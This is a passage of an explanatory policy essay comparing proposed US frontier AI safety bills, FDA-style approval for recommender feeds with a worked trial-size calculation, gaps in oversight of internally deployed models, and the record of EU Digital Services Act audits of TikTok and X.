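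Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if the president signed the bill in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after enactment. By early December 2026, a White House body called the SI Force had already given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

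The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is the only one of these bills with a full licensing system. According to Hashim and colleagues, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would evaluate the models. The burden would therefore fall on the developer, as in drug approval, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government has to act to stop a release.

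| Proposal | What triggers coverage | Which body acts | Can it stop a release? | Penalties | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Only if the developer refuses to take part | At least $1 million a day | None stated | In committee |
| Great American AI Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Commerce Department and outside auditors | No approval needed | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft from June |
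| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Commerce Department and licensed assessors | Yes, by emergency order | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | Blocks new duties in three areas | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Frontier models | Office of AI Security and independent assessors | Yes, if dangerous | Civil penalties | Leaves stronger laws in place | Published in November |
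| Warner's September bill | Advanced models | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Officials get 45 days with the model first | At least $100,000 a day in his July bill | None stated | Blocked on September 29 |
| Cantwell's framework | Frontier models | NIST, other government testers and outside groups | Undecided | Undecided, possibly civil or criminal | Undecided | Principles only |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | CAISI and the commerce secretary | Yes, if unacceptably dangerous | Civil penalties, plus liability for some harms | Leaves stronger laws in place | Discussion draft |
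| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department and independent assessors | Yes, no release without approval | Refusal of approval | Leaves stronger laws in place | Recently introduced |

The three newest bills all leave stronger state laws in place. This removes an objection that had divided Democrats over the June draft, but it also leaves out what Cruz and much of the industry wanted in return for federal rules. The final bill would still need at least a few Republican votes in the Senate. Any of these bills already introduced will expire when the new Congress begins in January.

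### What these bills leave out

None of these proposals would cover the video app, except possibly parts of Cantwell's framework. The FRONTIER Act regulates only models that are general in their output and adaptable to many tasks, and a recommender only picks videos. The new weight would not reach the bill's computing threshold either. Even if the bill covered the app, lost sleep would not count as a catastrophe, no matter how many teenagers it affected.

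These proposals would partly cover general chatbots, because many run on frontier models. Developers would have to study whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but not whether it encouraged a lonely teenager to keep talking. Adam Raine's death would not have met the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might not help a family like his either, because it covers harm to third parties, and Adam was a user.

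A start-up that builds a companion chatbot on another company's model would usually avoid even these duties, because it would not have trained a frontier model itself. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) similarly advised that, under the June draft, most companies using AI in their daily operations would have no new requirements.

Congress is considering protections for children separately. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April 2026, according to Warner's office (*Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). As its full name indicates, the bill deals with age verification and responsible dialogue in chatbots. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sponsored another bill that would require parental consent for children's accounts on companion chatbots. Neither bill would set up an agency to examine how companies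 train chatbots to hold people's attention. Cantwell's framework also mentions children and important decisions about people's lives, but its testing plans concern frontier models.

Sponsors have practical reasons for this narrow focus. A computing threshold is easy to check, and a weapons test causes fewer disputes over free speech than a rule about feeds. The 2023 outline from Hawley and Blumenthal was broader because it would have licensed high-risk uses as well as powerful models. A regulator that began with frontier models could regulate feeds later, but only if Congress passed another law.

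### Whether licensing protects large companies

Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* made the most common objection to licensing in the week of Altman's 2023 testimony. The free-market group argued that OpenAI could afford to comply but a small start-up could not, so a license would protect OpenAI from competition. If the law exempted small companies, they would have a reason to stay small. President Trump argued nearly the opposite in September 2026, writing that strong regulation would drive the industry leaders who asked for it "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

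Which of them is right depends on what the license requires. Waiting for approval can hurt a new company far more than paperwork does. A start-up that spends $20 million a month would spend $60 million during a three-month review, while an established rival kept selling its existing model. This is a serious problem for the MONITOR Act unless reviews are quick or small developers are exempt.

The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act answer much of the objection. A company needs a yearly audit only once it has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If each audit cost $5 million, three would come to at most 1.5% of that spending. That seems unlikely to keep a serious competitor out of the market or persuade one to stop growing.

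The thresholds create other problems. A company reaches the middle group only if it meets the spending threshold and has more than $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would not have to register or hire an auditor. The July text also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. A definition based on dangerous abilities, like Warner's, would avoid this problem but could cover small companies and open-source developers.

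Another reply is to require registration instead of approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer files a statement naming its owners and contacts, pays a fee and renews the statement each year. A developer that fails to do so faces a penalty of $10,000 a day. The bill gives officials no power to reject a developer because they dislike its model, so registration offers established companies little protection from competitors. It also does little for safety unless officials use the information to decide which developers to inspect.

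Americans for Prosperity also worried that officials would use licenses to make companies do what the government wanted. It asked whether a chatbot designed for conservatives would get one. That concern looks stronger after June 2026, when the administration imposed a license requirement on Anthropic while the two were in court over another matter. Published standards and prompt court review would make favoritism harder. Developers would need both most under a bill like the MONITOR Act, which lets an official block a release by withholding approval.

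## Whether a drug-style regulator would work for algorithms

Approval works for drugs partly because a pill stays the same from year to year, treats a named disease and has effects that doctors can measure. The video app's feed differs in all three respects, so an agency with all the FDA's powers could still supervise it badly.

### Where the comparison fits

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, draws on a meeting where former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists discussed whether AI needs its own FDA. Many concluded, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute, a research group that often criticizes large technology companies, took no position on creating an agency.

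| | A drug | The video app's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Stays the same after approval | Changes every week |
| Use | Treats a named disease | Shows people whatever they are likely to watch |
| Measure of success | An outcome that the FDA and the company agree on before the trial | Engagement, which the company chooses |
| Variation | Patients get the same pill, in a few doses | Each user gets different videos |
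| Harm through other people | Unusual, though antibiotic resistance is an example | Likely, because friends share videos and message each other at night |
| Outside checks | Doctors and insurers can refuse a poor drug | Nobody has to prescribe the app or pay for it |

The most obvious problem is that feeds change constantly. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, during which the video app would produce about 43 weekly versions of its feed. The FDA has faced a milder form of this problem with medical software. In 2022 Congress let it approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without applying again. An agency for feeds could similarly approve a testing procedure. The video app might then be allowed to adjust its weights as long as a trial showed that teenagers' use after midnight rose by less than 1%.

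The agency and the company would also have to agree on what to measure, which is called an end point in drug trials. The FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate end point, such as a smaller tumor, because it appears sooner than the result patients care about. Use after midnight, which the app already records, could be a surrogate for lost sleep. But a teenager who closes the app at midnight may open another one, and then her recorded use would fall without her sleeping any more. The agency would therefore have to check the surrogate against sleep data from time to time.

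Personalization makes averages misleading. If 1% of teenagers lose two hours of sleep and the rest lose none, the average loss is 72 seconds, which sounds harmless. A trial should therefore count serious cases as well as measure average sleep loss.

The comparison is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications better, because nobody can list every use of a general model in advance, and its developer may make no specific claim for officials to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute is more optimistic, and its *Safe before sale* (2023) applies lessons from the FDA directly to such models. The disagreement matters less if a law covers only a few named dangers. Officials can test whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon even if they don't know the model's other uses, though passing that test would not show that the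 model was safe in general.

The best argument for regulating algorithms like drugs is that it would produce information. Before the FDA, people knew little about the effects of many drugs. Companies later did much of the research because they could not sell a drug without it. No one knows how ranking weights affect teenagers' sleep, and the companies that could find out have little reason to. Requiring them to measure the effect would produce that knowledge even if the agency never blocked a change.

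### One trial, worked through

Suppose 1.0% of the video app's teenage users have serious sleep loss, which the agency defines as under five hours on most school nights. Officials want to know whether the new weight on watch time raises that share to 1.1%. The increase would be one more case per thousand teenage users, or 10,000 more cases if the app has 10 million teenage users.

The company randomly assigns teenagers to the old weight or the new one. The number it needs in each group is approximately

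n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate under the old weight, 0.010, and p₂ is the rate under the new one, 0.011. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. So

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.009900 + 0.010879) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 163,000

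The two groups together need about 326,000 teenagers. Large drug trials usually enroll a few hundred to a few thousand people, and one this size would be prohibitively expensive for most drug companies. The video app could run it with about 3% of its teenage users and a change to the software that assigns rankings. Smaller effects require many more people, because halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a rise to 1.05% would take about 637,000 users per group.

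In 2021 TikTok began a far larger test, withholding a new safety feature from about 10% of its US users. The feature was designed to stop the feed from repeatedly showing harmful subjects. The test affected about 15 million people, according to *TikTok's safety experiment* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about 92 times the size of one group in the video app's trial. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reported that TikTok wanted to know whether the feature reduced the time people spent on the app.

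Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, was one of the users who did not get the feature. An internal review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of them with themes of sadness or personal struggle (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). One death cannot show whether the feature would have helped him. Comparing self-harm among millions of users with and without it might have shown whether it helped people like him, but that was not the test's reported purpose. TikTok denies that its tests make the app less safe for the users in them.

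An agency that ordered trials would need rules to prevent this kind of harm. Drug trials require informed consent, and independent monitors can stop them early. But asking for consent can change the behavior being measured, since a teenager who agrees to join a sleep study may start going to bed earlier. The agency could reduce the risk of harm by testing potentially harmful features on as few people as possible, and by ending a test once a protective feature had clearly worked.

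The company can count minutes of viewing automatically, but to measure sleep it has to ask users or get data from their phones or watches. If one user in twenty answers a survey, the company must invite about 3.3 million teenagers per group to get 163,000 answers. Teenagers who are awake at 2 a.m. may also be more likely to answer.

A company that ran this trial on 52 harmless changes a year would expect 2.6 of them to show a false effect, and about half of those would suggest harm. The trial would also miss one in five real increases of this size. Harms too small to detect in any one trial could still add up, so the agency might want the company to keep a small group of users on last year's feed for comparison.

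The formula assumes that one user's ranking does not affect anyone else, but this can be false when friends are in different groups. A teenager with the new weight may send videos at midnight to a friend with the old one, and both may stay up.

Suppose the new weight would raise serious sleep loss by 0.1 percentage points if everyone had it, 0.06 from the user's own feed and 0.04 from friends' feeds. In a trial that splits users evenly, about half of each person's friends have the new weight, so friends' feeds add about 0.02 points in both groups. The rate is 1.08% in the group with the new weight and 1.02% in the other. The measured difference is therefore only 0.06 points, and the trial's chance of detecting an effect falls from 80% to about 39%. The company could honestly report that it found no significant effect.

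The bias can go the other way. If a girl with the new weight watches videos instead of messaging her friend, the friend may go to sleep earlier, which would make the new weight look worse than it is. A small trial also cannot show how creators will respond once the whole app has changed, as Europe's political parties responded after Facebook changed its feed in 2018.

The usual remedy is to assign whole groups of friends together, for example by school. This reduces statistical power because students at one school resemble each other. If each school has 500 users and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.01, the company needs about six times as many people, or nearly a million per trial group. A large platform has enough users for this, but a companion chatbot with 200,000 teenage users does not. Its company could still run a simpler trial that would detect a rise from 1.0% to about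 1.13%.

### Models that companies use only internally

A regulator that checks products before release assumes they do nothing important until the public has them. But AI developers increasingly use their best models inside the company, where the models write code, run experiments and help build later models. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems than customers would get.

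*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper by MIT researchers Kwon and Casper, examined how four sets of rules deal with internal deployment: the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It found that companies could avoid oversight under all four.

Definitions are part of the problem. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access, so its ban on deploying untested models would not cover a model used only inside the company. California and New York laws do cover internal use, and they require large developers to send officials a confidential summary of its risks every quarter. But some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a term neither law defines.

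Another difficulty is that a model can change after it is assessed. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to more tools. By March the model could do much more, although no single change was large enough to require a new report under criteria the company wrote. The video app's weekly changes cause the same problem.

Officials may also not know that a model exists if only the developer's employees use it, because customers, journalists and competitors can't see it as they would a public release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York partly solves this by making large developers register, though registration does not reveal which models they run internally.

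These models could affect feeds too. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that uses a powerful internal model to study users' behavior and emotional responses and improve its engagement algorithms. If such a model chose the video app's new weight, a law on model releases would not apply, because the public would use only the resulting feed and never the model itself.

A regulator that fully copied the FDA would have less trouble overseeing algorithms before release, because a drug company must submit its plan before the first human trial, years before any sale. Legislators leave a gap when they copy the approval step but not the supervision of development. The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act are meant to close that gap by covering internal models.

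Kwon and Casper also suggest starting oversight when a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would address the right danger, but regulators would have to rely on what companies report. A limit on the computing power a model uses internally would be easier to check, though it could miss a dangerous model that used little computing power. Under either rule, employees who report violations would need protection, since they may be the only witnesses.

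### One agency or many

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, and the commentator Tim O'Brien would strengthen existing agencies instead of creating a new one. The best argument for this is that algorithms are a method used across many industries. A bank regulator can recognize an unlawful loan refusal whether a person or a program made the decision, while a specialist in algorithms would have to learn banking, medicine and car safety. The AI Now Institute raises the related problem of deciding which companies belong to the AI industry, since including every company that develops AI for its own use would include Walmart.

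Tom Wheeler and Public Knowledge, who want a specialist body, can reply that no existing agency has the expertise to regulate feeds and companion chatbots, so there is no expert agency to strengthen. Existing agencies have also struggled with the algorithms they already examine. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that NIST tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers exposed the problem, NIST measured them and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people. The FDA itself has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks for AI medical devices.

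Those failures could also be an argument against a new agency, which would have to hire the same scarce people and would lack the FDA's experience. It would also take time to open. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began work a year after Congress created it, and its staff came partly from other agencies.

The two sides mostly have different products in mind. Existing agencies are the better choice for loans, hiring and medical devices, where the harm is familiar and the law already defines it. For feeds and companion chatbots, the realistic options are a new bureau inside the FTC or a new agency. The bureau could open sooner but might have the same tight budget and slow rulemaking as the rest of the FTC. Under either plan, it would help to have a small technical office that lent engineers to every agency, much like the one Ryan Calo proposed in 2014.

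### Capture, delay and hiring

Regulatory capture means an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The FDA's dependence on industry fees is a common example. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, which is higher than their share of its total 2026 budget. The FDA negotiates the fees with companies for five years at a time and reports back on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. It meets with industry much more often than with the public.

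Officials may also hope to work later for the companies they regulate, which gives them a reason not to offend those companies. Scott Gottlieb, as head of the FDA, promoted the development of biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs. Within four months of announcing his resignation, he joined the board of Pfizer, a leading maker of them. This doesn't show that he favored Pfizer in office, and cheaper copies of expensive drugs are a reasonable goal for any commissioner.

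An AI regulator would have an additional conflict of interest. Testing large models takes a great deal of computing power, and the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all sell products that the agency would examine. Government computers, like those at the national laboratories, could reduce the agency's dependence on these companies.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was comparable to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. They also thought that thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had made companies more cautious regardless of the law. Later comparisons with Britain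 still attributed part of the American decline to regulation, so Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but his estimate of how much is less reliable.

Caution is also safer for officials. The public blames them when a drug they approved kills people, while patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it exists. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, largely to speed up reviews, and reviews became much faster. An agency can therefore reduce delay by taking industry's money, but this makes it somewhat less independent.

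Peltzman's argument, like the worry about China, is a stronger objection to licensing frontier models than to testing feeds. Delaying a frontier model could hold up treatments it might help scientists find, while delaying a change to a feed would only leave users with the old ranking for a few more weeks.

Difficulty hiring makes both capture and delay harder to avoid. Agencies pay less than technology companies, and the best candidates often come from the industry and expect to return to it. Frances Haugen's idea that engineers could do a "tour of duty" in government allows for this. Strict limits on later employment would protect the agency's independence but discourage some of the people it most needs from joining. A compromise would be to let engineers return to the industry but bar them for a year or two from working for any company whose product they had examined.

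### The audits under Europe's Digital Services Act

Europe already supervises feeds under the Digital Services Act (DSA). A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must assess the "systemic risks" it creates, including risks to public health and minors, and reduce them. It must also hire an independent auditor every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, but companies do not need its approval to launch a feed.

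Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors often didn't assess compliance with duties the Commission was already investigating, reasoning that officials might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen. EY's contract with Meta left legal interpretation to Meta, so EY sometimes assessed Facebook using the company's own definitions of words such as "promptly".

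The auditors did even less on algorithms. EY confirmed that the main ranking factors in YouTube's code matched the ones YouTube listed publicly, but it gave no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's and Deloitte's reports included similar statements. According to Zornetta (2026), who studied all 19 reports, even transparency checks, which should be easier, ran into significant difficulties.

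X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was an exception. It concluded, among other things, that X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommender system. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, and he asks whether the audit system has already suffered "audit capture". X had a legal right to change auditors, and regular rotation can protect independence, but the other firms could see that the harshest auditor had lost its client.

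KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and finds that negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% in the second round of audits. Nineteen services still got a negative opinion overall. None got a negative opinion on the rules specific to recommender systems, but those rules mainly require companies to explain their ranking factors and offer a feed without profiling, so a platform can comply even if its feed keeps teenagers from sleeping. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in the subject.

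Raji and colleagues had warned of such results in 2022. They compared audits in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, and concluded that audits need independently chosen and paid auditors, access to data, clear standards and public reports. The DSA provides for access and public reports, but each company picks and pays its auditor, and nobody has set a clear standard for an acceptable feed. Publication is also limited. The Commission refused a journalist's request for X's risk assessment, and the EU's ombudsman found that it was wrong to do so without examining the document individually, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

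The Commission's own investigations have achieved more, though slowly. By KPMG's count, 58 requests for information had led to 15 investigations, two sets of binding commitments and one fine. The Commission imposed that fine, of €120 million, on X in December 2025, two years after opening the case. It was for failures of transparency, not for harm from X's feed.

Cases about design followed in 2026. In February the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scroll and other features could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". On November 6 the Commission challenged TikTok's recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with videos on one subject,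 such as sadness or body image, the more of them the feed shows.

According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials had spent two and a half years building tools for the second case. They obtained internal documents and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They said they did not need the exact algorithm. They concluded that TikTok's tools for breaking the loop did not work and that tapping "not interested", for example, stopped having an effect after a while. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results. TikTok can still contest the findings.

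The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch. That would directly affect TikTok's new weight. In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from choosing content for children based on engagement signals alone.

An American agency could use investigators and demand internal documents, as the Commission did, but it would find the rest of the case against TikTok harder to copy. The Commission's finding depends partly on what the videos are about, so a similar finding in the United States would invite a First Amendment challenge.
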